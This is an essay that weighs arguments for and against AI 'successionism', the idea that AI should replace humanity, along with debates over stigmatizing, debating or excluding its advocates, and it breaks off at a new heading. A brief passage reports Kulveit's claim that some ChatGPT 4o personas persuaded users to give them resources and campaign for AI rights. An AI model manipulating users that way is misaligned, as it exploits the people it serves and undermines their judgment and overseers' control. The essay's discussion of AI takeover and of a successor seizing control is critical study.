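Daniel Faggella's argument starts from the judgment that a person should be saved from a fire rather than a mouse. Most people share it, and they would say it is partly because people can love, make plans and understand what is happening to them. Faggella then imagines a being "above man as man is above rodents". Anyone who ranks people above mice because of their minds should apparently rank that being above people. In his view, a worthy successor would be more valuable than all of humanity because it would be more capable, more intelligent and better at surviving.

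One reply is that moral worth doesn't keep rising with ability. Few people think a brilliant physicist has a stronger right to life than a person who struggled at school. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared equal moral standing to being inside a circle, where points near the center are no more inside than points near the edge. For Rawls, a being has this standing if it is able to have a conception of its own good and a sense of justice. A superintelligence might far exceed us in both abilities without having a greater claim to justice.

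Faggella could object that humans have drawn the line to favor themselves. But the line isn't arbitrary, because humans, unlike mice, can understand a proposal to replace them and refuse it.

Suppose, however, that greater minds do have greater worth. People who value humans above mice don't conclude that all mice should die. They would need a further reason, such as a shortage of space or food. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more pleasure from everything than we do that, according to utilitarianism, we should sacrifice ourselves to it. He considered this an objection to utilitarianism. Faggella's successor would also have to be unable to coexist with us, because otherwise we could have both.

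His list of qualities raises a further problem, because capability and survival are not obviously good in themselves. A virus that nobody can eradicate is very good at surviving. Substituting a more scientific quality, such as complexity, doesn't help much. Mathematicians often measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that could produce something. By that measure, a string of random digits is about as complex as anything of its length can be, which isn't usually what people mean when they say they value complexity.

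Faggella's test is whether you would gladly let the AI run the world, which works only if the AI hasn't manipulated you into feeling that way. Kulveit warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model that few people would want running the future, had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A much more capable system would be more persuasive whether or not it had greater moral worth.

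Kulveit also accuses successionists of switching between two claims. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable. The ambitious one is that the forms we are likely to get, if nobody prevents them, are good. A speaker can defend the modest claim when challenged and then go back to arguing as if he had established the ambitious one. He can support the modest claim just by describing a conceivable AI that would deserve to succeed us, but the ambitious one requires evidence about the systems that companies are building under the pressures they face now.

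Faggella's insistence on worthiness partly protects him from this accusation, because his definition of a worthy successor excludes nearly every imaginable AI. It also means that his argument gives nobody a reason to hand over control until somebody can tell a worthy successor from one that is merely persuasive.

### Whether existence contains too much suffering

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues against having children on grounds unrelated to AI. He compares a person who exists with one who never does. For the person who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. For the one who never exists, Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure isn't bad because nobody misses it. Existing therefore has a disadvantage and never existing has none, so he concludes that coming into existence is always a harm.

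Some ordinary judgments support him. Most people think a couple have a duty not to have a child who they know would live in agony, but no duty to have one who would be happy. Few people mourn the happy inhabitants Mars never had, but most would be glad to learn that it never had miserable ones.

But Benatar's conclusion is so strong that it casts doubt on his reasoning. He accepts that a blissful life with a single pinprick would be worse than no life. Someone who finds that absurd can reject the claim that the missing pleasure doesn't count, or say that the missing pain is merely not bad, rather than good. In *Do not go gentle*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen makes the subtler argument that accepting that an additional happy person doesn't make the world better doesn't commit anyone to thinking extinction desirable. On his account, the argument for extinction depends on misunderstanding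 what it means for adding a happy life to be neutral.

*Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* is a post on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. It lists Benatar's argument and five others. One is that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Another is that humans might one day cause suffering on an astronomical scale, perhaps by creating digital minds and mistreating them. A third is that future humans might destroy inhabited planets with weapons that travel at nearly the speed of light. The last two are that we have damaged nature too much and that we deserve extinction as punishment for slavery, the Holocaust and the world wars.

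The argument from punishment is the weakest, because extinction would punish the victims of those crimes and billions of people born after them. The arguments from suffering are more serious, but they don't clearly favor extinction even if we accept their moral premises. Readers of the post pointed out that wild animals would keep suffering after we were gone, and that no other species could do anything about it. One suggested that an advanced civilization might eventually rescue suffering beings elsewhere in the universe. A self-described antinatalist objected to being grouped with people who want to end humanity, and asked who would take care of the other animals if we didn't.

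Several readers also noted that most people who give priority to suffering don't endorse causing extinction. One gave the practical reason that conflict, polarization and careless AI development make both extinction and vast suffering more likely, so a person who fears suffering should oppose them too.

Benatar's claim that existence is a harm is a strange reason to want an AI successor, because creating trillions of conscious machines would repeat that harm on a larger scale. A successionist who thinks existence is good enough to justify creating them can't also argue that humans should die out because existence is bad. He could say that machines would suffer less than we do, but he would then need evidence about how machines feel.

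### Why the burden of proof should be higher

These arguments are not silly, but none of them shows that humanity should end, which is enough to reject the conclusion even by an ordinary standard of proof. Critics want a higher standard because of what would happen if people acted on the conclusion and it were wrong.

Suppose a plan would produce a gain G if its supporters were right and a loss L if they were wrong. If p is the probability that they are right, the plan is worthwhile on average only when pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L). If the gain and loss are equal, p must be above 50%, and if the loss is nine times the gain, p must be above 90%. Criminal courts reason similarly. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies that a jury should be about 91% sure before it convicts.

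On this reasoning, the standard depends on how bad a mistaken extinction would be. On a further-loss view, the loss, L, includes the whole human future. On an equivalence view, it still includes more than eight billion lives if extinction happens violently.

A successionist could answer that the gain is enormous too, because better minds might fill the universe. If so, L and G might be about equal, and he would need to be only slightly more than 50% sure. But this ignores that extinction can't be reversed. Kulveit stresses that we don't fully understand consciousness and value, and might destroy something important without knowing what it was.

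Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AI successors would be 100 points better than humanity and a 40% chance that they would be 100 points worse. Replacing humanity now would gain 20 points on average. But if he could wait and find out, he would replace humanity only if the successors were better, which would raise the average gain to 60 points. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay itself reduces the gain by more than 40 points. Even a person who thinks replacement would probably be good can have a strong reason to oppose it now.

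Waiting makes sense only if people can eventually learn whether an AI is conscious. Otherwise, it has a downside and no benefit. Kulveit is more hopeful. He thinks people could become much smarter and wiser, individually and together, and that a decision to hand over control would deserve more respect if they made it after that.

The same stakes can also make people worry about preventing extinction. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* argues that even a slim chance that humanity's survival causes astronomical harm should be taken seriously, because the harm would be so great. So a demand for caution seems to favor whichever side describes the larger disaster. But if humanity survives and later discovers good reasons to die out, people can still stop having children, whereas nobody could correct a mistaken extinction. The post asks only for more research, which is reasonable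 when the stakes are high on both sides.

Many people who sympathize with the arguments accept a stricter standard for acting on them. When a participant in the discussion of the post had to say whether to push a button that would end all life painlessly, the answer was no, out of "epistemic humility", and that as many philosophers as possible should discuss it first. (The same participant might have pushed it if only a few like-minded people existed.)

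### What consent adds

The burden of proof is even heavier because other people would bear the consequences. A mountaineer's right to take a 10% risk of dying does not entitle him to impose that risk on everyone in the valley, even if he sincerely believes that they would benefit.

Societies impose risks without unanimous consent when they allow cars or build power stations. But people who dislike those decisions can usually vote against them, sue or move, and a later government can change the policy. None of this is possible once people are dead or an AI has taken permanent control.

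Even a majority vote might not be enough. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up freedom for good. A vote to hand the future permanently to AI would have the same defect, and it would also bind those who voted against it.

Kulveit goes further and says that living people have no right to make such a decision for everyone who might come later, or to betray the ancestors who suffered to get us here. Both grounds are weaker than the fact that the billions of people alive today haven't agreed, which is a strong enough objection on its own. Our ancestors wanted many things that we have rightly abandoned, and someone who takes an equivalence view will say that nobody can wrong a person who never exists.

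Lack of consent is a much weaker objection to voluntary extinction than to a successionist plan to let AI take over while most people object. Benatar asks for no power over anyone. A woman who decides not to have children takes nothing away from her neighbors, and if everyone freely made the same choice, nobody would be overruled. Antinatalists also appeal to consent, since no child agrees to be born. The usual answer is that a child can't agree to stay unborn either, and that most people, once they are old enough to judge, are glad to be alive.

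### Holding the view, getting a hearing and acting on it

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how sure scientists should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. He compared testing a drug for a lethal ingredient with checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. The tester needs to be much surer about the drug, because a mistake could kill people.

By that reasoning, a private opinion that humanity should end needs only ordinary justification. Friends may tell the person who holds it that he is wrong, but even a badly mistaken opinion harms no one until it affects what he does. An attempt to bring about extinction must meet the highest standard. It is harder to set a standard for speech, because speech is an act that spreads an opinion.

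In Mill's best-known example, newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish a man who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. The difference is whether the words, in the circumstances, urge people on to a harmful act. Mill would also allow punishment for encouraging people to kill a tyrant, but only if someone then acted and the act was probably connected with the speech. American courts have a similar rule, under which the government may punish advocacy only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

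Faggella's lecture to a room that included lab researchers was much closer to a newspaper article than to a speech outside the corn-dealer's house, because his listeners had time to think and opponents would answer him. Mill's test would also protect Benatar's book. It would not protect a speech urging engineers with access to a dangerous model to disable its safeguards that night, or an online post urging readers to bomb fertility clinics.

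Mill's example of the mob fits AI imperfectly. A mob is dangerous because it acts before anyone can calm it down, and Mill trusted that people with more time would correct their errors through discussion. AI researchers can spend years calmly persuading each other to build something, and then build it. They would have time to hear the other side, but that helps only if they listen, and the rest of us would have no chance to correct their mistake afterward.

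Karl Popper, a philosopher who had fled Austria before the Nazis took over, was more concerned with movements that destroy the freedom they rely on. In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that unlimited tolerance would lead to the disappearance of tolerance. People often cite this "paradox of tolerance" as a reason to silence views they find abhorrent. But Popper said that suppressing intolerant philosophies would be most unwise as long as people could answer them with arguments and public opinion could keep them in check. He claimed a right to use force if their followers refused to argue, or learned to answer arguments with "fists or pistols".

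Successionists mostly argue with their critics. Faggella invited an opponent to speak at his own event, and Sutton listened to Patel's objections and agreed with some of them. So they don't meet Popper's condition for suppression, although Guy Edward Bartkus, who used a bomb, did. A successionist who used the word "speciesist" to avoid answering a question would be behaving badly, but a critic could still reply.

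Rawls argued that people who would deny liberty to others may not complain when others deny it to them, since a person can complain only about violations of principles he accepts himself. But he didn't think this gave everyone else permission to silence them. In a just society, tolerant citizens should restrict an intolerant group only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger. He hoped that members of such a group would gradually come to value free institutions by living under them, unless the group was strong enough to impose its will at once or grew too quickly for this to happen.

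On Rawls's account, a successionist who would impose AI rule on people who object has no right to complain if they refuse to tolerate him. One who insists on a voluntary transition keeps that right, because he hasn't denied anyone's liberty. Others may restrict either one only if they have the kind of evidence of danger that reasonable people in general would accept, and not just because his view disgusts them.

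Rawls was thinking of religious sects, which usually need many members before they can threaten a state, but a few people with enough computers might be able to do the same. In a summary of a podcast interview, Qureshi reports the argument that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs affect decisions for all of civilization. If so, the movement's size is a poor guide to its danger, and what its members control is a better one. This favors limiting their access to technology rather than their speech.

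All three philosophers were mainly discussing what a government may force people to do. A conference can decline to invite Faggella without violating his rights, just as a newspaper can decline an article. Mill thought we may avoid people whose conduct we dislike and warn others about them. But he also feared that social disapproval could silence people as effectively as the law, so he would not have wanted everyone to shun a person merely for an opinion.

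### Listening to someone without letting him build

Asking for a far stronger case while refusing to listen to it is somewhat circular, because critics would have to hear successionists' arguments to find out whether any were excellent. Mill added that people who never hear a false opinion challenge a true one soon forget why the true one is true, so they keep repeating it but can't defend it.

Kulveit, who thinks successionism is both false and dangerous, says that many people defend humanity by denying that AI will become very capable, and that this defense will fail as AI improves. He also thinks it is unsound to deny flatly that an AI could ever matter morally. Someone who has heard only these two defenses will be badly prepared for a successionist who asks what we would owe to a powerful AI that could suffer. They would do better with the arguments from irreversibility and consent, which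 still hold if the AI is brilliant and can feel pain.

Successionists sometimes compare themselves to the first opponents of slavery or cruelty to animals, whose views also seemed outrageous at the time. The comparison is a reason to hear successionists out, but it doesn't make them right. The earlier reformers wanted to protect more beings without getting rid of anyone.

But critics can accept all of this and still refuse to let a successionist build powerful AI. An airline would be foolish to employ a pilot who believed his passengers would be better off dead. Keeping him out of the cockpit would not violate his freedom to write a book about that belief, debate it on television or vote for a party that shared it. The right to a hearing allows a successionist to try to convince people, but it does not entitle him to build the technology before he has convinced them.

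Sutton is a real and harder case. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he has co-founded Oak Lab with a former student to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from humans. They are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Sutton wants any transition to be voluntary, but he also wants people to welcome it, and they can reasonably ask what he would do if his agents turned out to be dangerous and the public said no.

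Excluding successionists from AI labs simply because of their opinions would be a mistake. Ambitious people would learn to hide their views, employers would often misjudge who held them, and a lab that employed no successionists might still be reckless.

The US military offers a precedent for a narrower restriction. It screens people who work with nuclear weapons and removes those whose attitude or behavior makes them unreliable. Those who fail lose access to the weapons but can still speak and vote freely. An AI company could apply a similar check to the few employees who can switch off safeguards or approve the release of a dangerous model, because someone in those jobs who welcomed a disaster could let it happen.

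For everyone else, a rule about conduct makes more sense. A government could require any developer to show that a powerful system is safe before building it, whatever the developer thinks of humanity. The objections about irreversibility and consent apply just as much to a developer who dreads extinction but runs a 10% risk of causing it.

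## Does condemning the view weaken it, or does debating it spread it?

Successionists have a right to a hearing, but their critics still have to choose whether to denounce, debate or ignore them. The choice affects people who already think AI should replace humanity, AI developers who haven't made up their minds, and a public that has mostly never heard of the idea. A denunciation that makes believers more stubborn might still discourage undecided developers from adopting the view.

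### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit explains how the view could spread without anyone winning an argument. He starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Clashing beliefs also create a kind of error, which people feel as the discomfort psychologists call cognitive dissonance. People tend to keep and pass on an idea that relieves this discomfort, even if it is false.

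Most people who work on advanced AI know the basic argument that humans might lose control of it, but still work to make it more capable. They also want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit calls this tension the builder's dilemma. He adds that people grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, want to be on the winning side and have learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better. He expects the tension to be strongest in people close to the development of human-level AI.

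Successionism gives such a person an ideal story, one that makes him a hero, puts him on the right side of history and promises a good future. If AIs are humanity's children, the engineer who trains them is helping to raise the next generation, and if their rise is inevitable, he can't be blamed for it. Kulveit thinks people build these stories from ideas they already know, such as disgust at human cruelty, guilt about the environment and admiration for those who fought racism.

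But Kulveit says successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. A developer can also tell himself that the good guys had better build AI first, that he has to work at a lab to make AI safe, or that the risk isn't very high.

If Kulveit is right, condemnation could have opposite effects on an undecided developer. Calling him a villain makes him more uncomfortable, which gives him more reason to want a comforting story. But successionism would comfort him less if his colleagues found it disgraceful. He might quit, or he might decide that the risk is low and carry on. Successionism would lose a potential recruit either way, but AI development would slow only if he quit.

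Some of Kulveit's readers thought other reactions were more likely. One expected acceptance to be the most common, comparing AI to death, which people accept as inevitable, avoid thinking about or describe as meaningful. Another wondered whether he himself found it comforting to believe that catastrophe was almost certain, because then his own failures would hardly matter. If hope, resignation and despair can all relieve the tension, as these comments suggest, it is hard to say what a developer would have to believe to prove the theory wrong.

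The theory makes predictions that researchers could check, though nobody seems to have done so. If it is right, successionism should be more common among people who build the most powerful systems than among computer scientists who don't, and some believers should lose interest after changing jobs.

Critics may not be able to contain the idea by ignoring it, either. Kulveit expects AI systems to spread milder versions of it themselves. The chatbot personas that hold users' attention often claim to be conscious or talk about a partnership between humans and AI. Companies also train their products to seem harmless, which works against this spread, and he doesn't know what the overall effect will be.

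*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* describes how the idea could eventually win over the public. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy, and tens of thousands starved. The essay notes that they would have voted to kill the cattle. It predicts that people who gradually lose power to AI will develop a culture that explains why this is moral progress. If so, the public's current distaste for the idea may not last.

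### Explaining a belief instead of answering it

The obvious objection to Kulveit's approach is that he explains why his opponents believe something before showing that they are wrong. One reader pointed out that people could dismiss almost any belief this way. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, has suggested that people enjoy worrying about AI because it makes them feel they have an important secret. That may be true of some of them, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Another reader complained that most people interested in how ideas spread want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong, so they don't bother to run experiments.

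Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict events or solve a practical problem. He also thinks questions about value are so hard that people without philosophical training can find impressive reasons for almost any position. He says that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms he describes, and that competent ones who examine the arguments find clear mistakes.

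This reply only partly succeeds, because there are exceptions, such as Derek Shiller, and because a view's unpopularity among philosophers doesn't explain why an engineer holds it. If the arguments contain clear mistakes, critics can point them out and have less need to speculate about anyone's motives.

Kulveit's readers credit Richard Ngo with a related worry about escalation. The commenter, who seems to be Ngo, called the post a new weapon that the AI safety camp has developed to defeat successionism. Accelerationists and people who worry about AI have long attributed each other's views to psychology, but this weapon is more sophisticated than calling worriers neurotic. The commenter thought someone could write much the same post about AI safety. He would have preferred three separate posts: a neutral one on how ideas spread, then one refuting successionism, and only then one on why people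 believe it. He admitted making a similar mistake in an essay of his own, which he had become reluctant to share with people who didn't already agree with his politics.

Kulveit accepted that he should have used several ideologies as examples. He said he had similar concerns about the beliefs of people who expect AI to cause doom, and had made notes for a post about them. But he found that readers didn't see the point of an abstract account without an example. He also had the impression that explaining how any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. If so, each side can use such explanations against the other without settling whether AI should replace humanity.

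The method may still help undecided developers if they apply it to themselves. Kulveit advises people to pause when they find an elegant solution to their discomfort, especially one that makes them a hero. A developer can take this advice without conceding anything to a critic. But telling a convinced successionist that he holds his view because it soothes him gives him no argument to answer, and he will probably take it as an insult.

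### The case for stigma

Other critics want to stigmatize anyone who builds very powerful AI. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller defended this strategy in an online discussion of Nate Soares's post urging people to speak more bravely about AI danger. Miller wanted campaigners to denounce AI developers as traitors to the species. He would offer developers redemption after months of shame and ostracism if they quit, told the public what they had seen and joined the fight against superintelligence.

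Miller argued that people have always used shame to enforce cooperation. He credited stigma with helping to defeat slavery and discourage the use of chemical weapons and landmines. He also thought a ban on superintelligence would depend on stigma, because police and soldiers won't use force against AI developers unless they believe the ban is morally right. He said people had already tried friendly discussion for ten years, and the companies were still moving faster than safety research.

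His examples show that successful movements have often used stigma, but not how often stigma fails. American temperance campaigners stigmatized alcohol for decades, won a national ban in 1920 and lost it 13 years later. Stigmatizing slavery or landmines also isn't quite the same as telling every employee of a company that they are evil.

An Anthropic employee objected that the description was inaccurate. He thought most people at AI labs ranged from people of ordinary moral character, who tell themselves a vague story about doing good, to deeply principled people trying to improve the world. He worked on making AI more capable because he thought it reduced the risk of extinction overall, but he saw about a 25% chance that this was a horrible mistake. He also warned that anyone who heard lab staff called evil and then met some of them would stop trusting the speaker.

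Miller called this special pleading. He said that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligence could kill about 8 billion, and that AI workers feel morally superior to tobacco workers only because society hasn't stigmatized them yet. The comparison is fair as to the possible harm, but it is weak evidence about a person's character unless that person knows about the harm. Another participant argued more narrowly that people can be responsible for damage they didn't intend. The Anthropic employee then agreed that it was reasonable to accuse people at the major labs of something like negligence or willful ignorance.

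Several people in the discussion wanted to stigmatize the work without calling everyone who does it evil. One had joined protests outside AI companies and thought it might be reasonable to prosecute their staff, but he was unsure what many of them were like as people. He pointed out that you can't just apologize after wrongly persuading others to shun someone. Another said that calling people evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually, but made an exception for those who still endorse killing everyone after reflecting on it.

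That exception is the best case for stigmatizing successionists in particular, because someone who wants humanity gone can't say, as a lab employee can, that he never wanted anyone to die. But it would apply to far fewer people than Miller wanted to denounce. It would exclude anyone who accepts succession only if people agree to it, as Richard Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel he does.

The participants also disagreed about timing. One argued that calling people evil creates a "moral-duel", in which onlookers must decide whether the accused or the accuser is the bad one. The accuser will probably win if 90% of people already agree with him, but if only 1% do, he may lose credibility he needs to persuade others. Militant vegans have this problem because most people eat meat. Miller replied that most people already worry about AI, and that campaigners only need to show these people that they are the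 majority.

The polls give each of them some support. The person who warned about moral duels cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and only 12% disagreed. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports another poll in which every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. Many people will agree with a statement about extinction without caring enough to shun their neighbor over it. The accusers would almost certainly have a large majority on the narrower question of whether humanity should be replaced, so stigma is more likely to succeed against successionists than against AI developers in general.

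### What condemnation does to the people condemned

Boaz Barak, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI and was one of the people Miller hoped to shame, doubted that the tactic would work. He said the comparisons with the Nazis in the thread made him less willing to talk to people who held such positions. He thought radicals often delay the causes they support, even when people later conclude that they were right.

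Barak isn't a successionist, and he could have had a motive for saying that criticism of his employer doesn't work. But he did respond to criticism that was severe without being insulting. Another participant told him that people at AI labs might be committing the greatest atrocity in history, but added that he respected those who treated their position as a momentous responsibility, and asked Barak to treat his that way. Barak then edited his comment to make it less sarcastic, which was a very small concession.

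Critch thinks Yann LeCun's public arguments got worse partly because safety advocates were rude to him. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch regrets not having objected to the rudeness at the time. He also feared that the public would treat Altman, Hassabis and Amodei badly and make honest discussion with them harder.

The claim about LeCun is one observer's judgment. Testing it would require comparing LeCun's statements from before and after the rudeness, ideally without knowing which were which, and finding similar researchers whom nobody had insulted. Even if Critch is right about LeCun, insults could still have discouraged younger researchers from agreeing with LeCun, an effect Critch doesn't try to measure.

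There is better evidence that a non-judgmental approach can change minds. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported three field experiments on prejudice against unauthorized immigrants and transgender people. The experiments involved 230 canvassers, who spoke to 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the first experiment, some canvassers only gave arguments for policies that would help immigrants. Others gave the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging what the voters said.

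Arguments alone had no measurable effect. The conversations that included stories reduced prejudice and opposition to the policies for at least four months, but only by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. This could matter in a close election but would rarely turn a convinced opponent into a supporter.

It is harder to generalize from those voters to a researcher who has thought about machine minds for years and whose career depends on them. Stories about immigrants can remind a voter of a time when someone treated him as an outsider. The equivalent is unclear for a person who thinks AIs would have more valuable lives than ours, though he could talk about the people he would miss. The canvassers also didn't compare kindness with insults, so the experiments don't show that condemnation backfires. They suggest that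 a respectful debate consisting only of arguments may not persuade believers either.

### When a debate spreads the idea

A debate also reaches people who didn't hold the view before, so whether it spreads successionism depends partly on how common the view already is in the audience.

Suppose that a debate persuades 20% of the listeners who lean toward successionism to give it up, and wins over 0.1% of the other listeners. These percentages are invented. If 1% of an audience of 10,000 AI developers lean toward it, successionism loses 20 supporters and gains about 10. If a broadcast reaches a million members of the public, of whom only 0.1% lean toward it, successionism loses 200 supporters and gains about 1,000.

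At these rates, a debate reduces support if more than about 0.5% of the audience already lean toward the view. A very good opponent could change the result. If the broadcast won over only 0.01% of the other listeners, the view would gain about 100 supporters and lose 200.

A new believer at a leading lab could also do more harm than many believers elsewhere. But it generally makes more sense to debate successionism among AI developers, many of whom have already heard of the idea, than to introduce it to a large audience.

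Ignoring successionism works only if other people ignore it too. One of Kulveit's readers thought the view might be so distasteful that it would fail without a response, but he wouldn't count on that, because large podcasts were giving its advocates a platform. Once a popular host has interviewed a successionist, a critic who refuses to appear on the same show leaves listeners with only one side of the argument.

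### What the public hears

Some campaigners want to make successionism better known because they expect people to hate it. On an online forum for effective altruists, one argued that most people want their grandchildren and culture to survive, and that learning how some AI researchers think would cause a moral backlash against the industry. Another participant warned that "AI researchers" is a broad category that includes people who work on obscure mathematical problems. A backlash against all of them would punish many people who have nothing to do with powerful AI.

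The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how quickly the public can become alarmed. Axios reports that his post, which accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives, drew over 110 million views. The warning caused much more alarm when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and said that he and others there really believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger frightened people by describing his own beliefs, without having to call anyone evil.

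Both men were talking about the risk of extinction, not about wanting it, but successionists' own words could alarm the public in much the same way.

Harsh critics may still help more moderate ones. For *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments in which 2,772 participants read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights or climate movement. Participants supported the moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, even though its description stayed the same.

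Radical demands alone didn't produce this effect. That makes the experiments hard to apply to insults, which are more extreme than a polite letter but much less so than arson. It also suggests that successionists who call for human extinction wouldn't automatically make a milder plan, such as handing most decisions to AI, seem reasonable.

The participants read short descriptions and answered questions soon afterward. In a real campaign, opponents would have several years to try to blame the moderates for what the radicals did. The experiments also measured public support, not whether people in the criticized industry became more willing to cooperate.

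### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, an act of violence tested whether people would distinguish the AI safety movement from its most extreme sympathizers. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) alleges that he carried a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors, with names and addresses.

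Nobody was hurt. In May, the accused man denied charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, as WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports. His lawyer said he had been having a mental health crisis and had publicly supported peaceful measures against AI. In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

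The safety movement condemned the attack quickly. In Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, says that violence and intimidation have no place in the conversation about AI. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, said the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, although someone had flagged one as ambiguous.

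Many people outside the movement were less disapproving. Transformer describes social media users who joked about the attack or asked how to help pay the suspect's bail. These comments don't show what most people think, because those who were horrified may not have commented, but they do show that campaigners' condemnation doesn't control how the public reacts.

Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports. The same article says it is unclear why the suspect turned from online discussion to violence. Insults, calm predictions of extinction, his illness or something else might have radicalized him. He is also accused of attacking the head of a company that takes risks with AI, not someone who had called for human extinction.

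Transformer argues that warnings about extinction don't reliably cause violence, since decades of dire climate warnings have led to fewer attacks on oil executives than one might expect. It adds that political organizing gives angry people something better to do. This is plausible, but even a tiny rate of violence matters when the audience is huge. If 110 million people saw a message and one in 10 million responded with an attack, there would be 11 attackers. Speakers can't reduce that number to zero, but they can avoid suggesting violence.

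The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The group could dismiss him for appearing to encourage arson without deciding whether it is ever right to call a developer evil.

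### Whether exclusion removes the danger or hides it

People who want to exclude successionists can point to research on banned online communities. In 2015, the discussion site Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including one for mocking fat people and another for racism against Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) analyzed over 100 million posts and comments and found that more of the forums' users left Reddit than expected. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to didn't become noticeably more hateful.

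That was a success for Reddit, but it doesn't show what the people who left did elsewhere. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two communities, one of Donald Trump supporters and the other of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them, and both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalization.

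A smaller community can therefore be more dangerous. Suppose 1% of a forum's 1,000 members are willing to act on an extreme view. If a ban reduces the forum to 400 members but raises that share to 3%, the number willing to act rises from 10 to 12. These figures are invented, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured people's writing rather than their actions. Still, exclusion can slow an idea's spread among the public while making its remaining supporters more extreme.

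None of these researchers on persuasion, protest or bans studied AI developers. Reddit users lost a place to talk, whereas a developer who loses his job loses his income and his access to powerful systems, though he may be able to regain both by joining a competitor.

An xAI engineer reportedly lost his job in 2025 after posting in support of a worthy successor to humanity. When another user said they would prefer their child to live, he replied, "Selfish tbh." The best available account is thin and comes from TechIssuesToday, a small technology site. It quotes his statement that he left because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy", and reports that xAI fired him. It is unclear whether the company objected to his belief, the way he expressed it or the bad publicity.

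If xAI did fire him for the posts, the firing removed one person's access to the company's systems and taught any colleagues who agreed with him to keep quiet. His bluntness may already have harmed successionism more than a critic could have, since few parents would be attracted to a view whose supporter called them selfish for wanting their child to live. The public can't react that way to people who share his opinion but express it only in private.

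Openness also has limits as a way of finding dangerous people. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted on a public forum for about two years, and his messages gave little indication of the alleged attack to come.

Researchers could still estimate how common successionism is without asking anyone to admit to it. Each developer would toss a coin in private and answer yes if it came up heads. Those who got tails would say truthfully whether they thought AI should replace humanity. Nobody could tell whether a particular yes was due to the coin. But if 53% of the answers were yes, the coin would account for about 50 points. The other 3 would come from the half of the developers who answered truthfully, so about 6% of developers would hold the view.

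But the coin makes the result less precise. With 1,000 developers, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost nobody to about one in eight. With 10,000, it would be about two points, but the survey would probably need several companies to cooperate.

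## What could be agreed with people who welcome humanity's replacement?

Successionists and people who want humanity to survive can reach an agreement without changing each other's minds. They disagree about who should inherit the distant future, but both should oppose leaving it to a machine that feels nothing and spends the galaxy's resources on something pointless. Even by successionists' standards, humanity would then have died for nothing. Successionists who think careless developers could create a worthless successor therefore have their own reason to want developers to be careful. Successionists disagree about this risk, which affects what they say about racing and regulation.

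### What successionists say about racing and control

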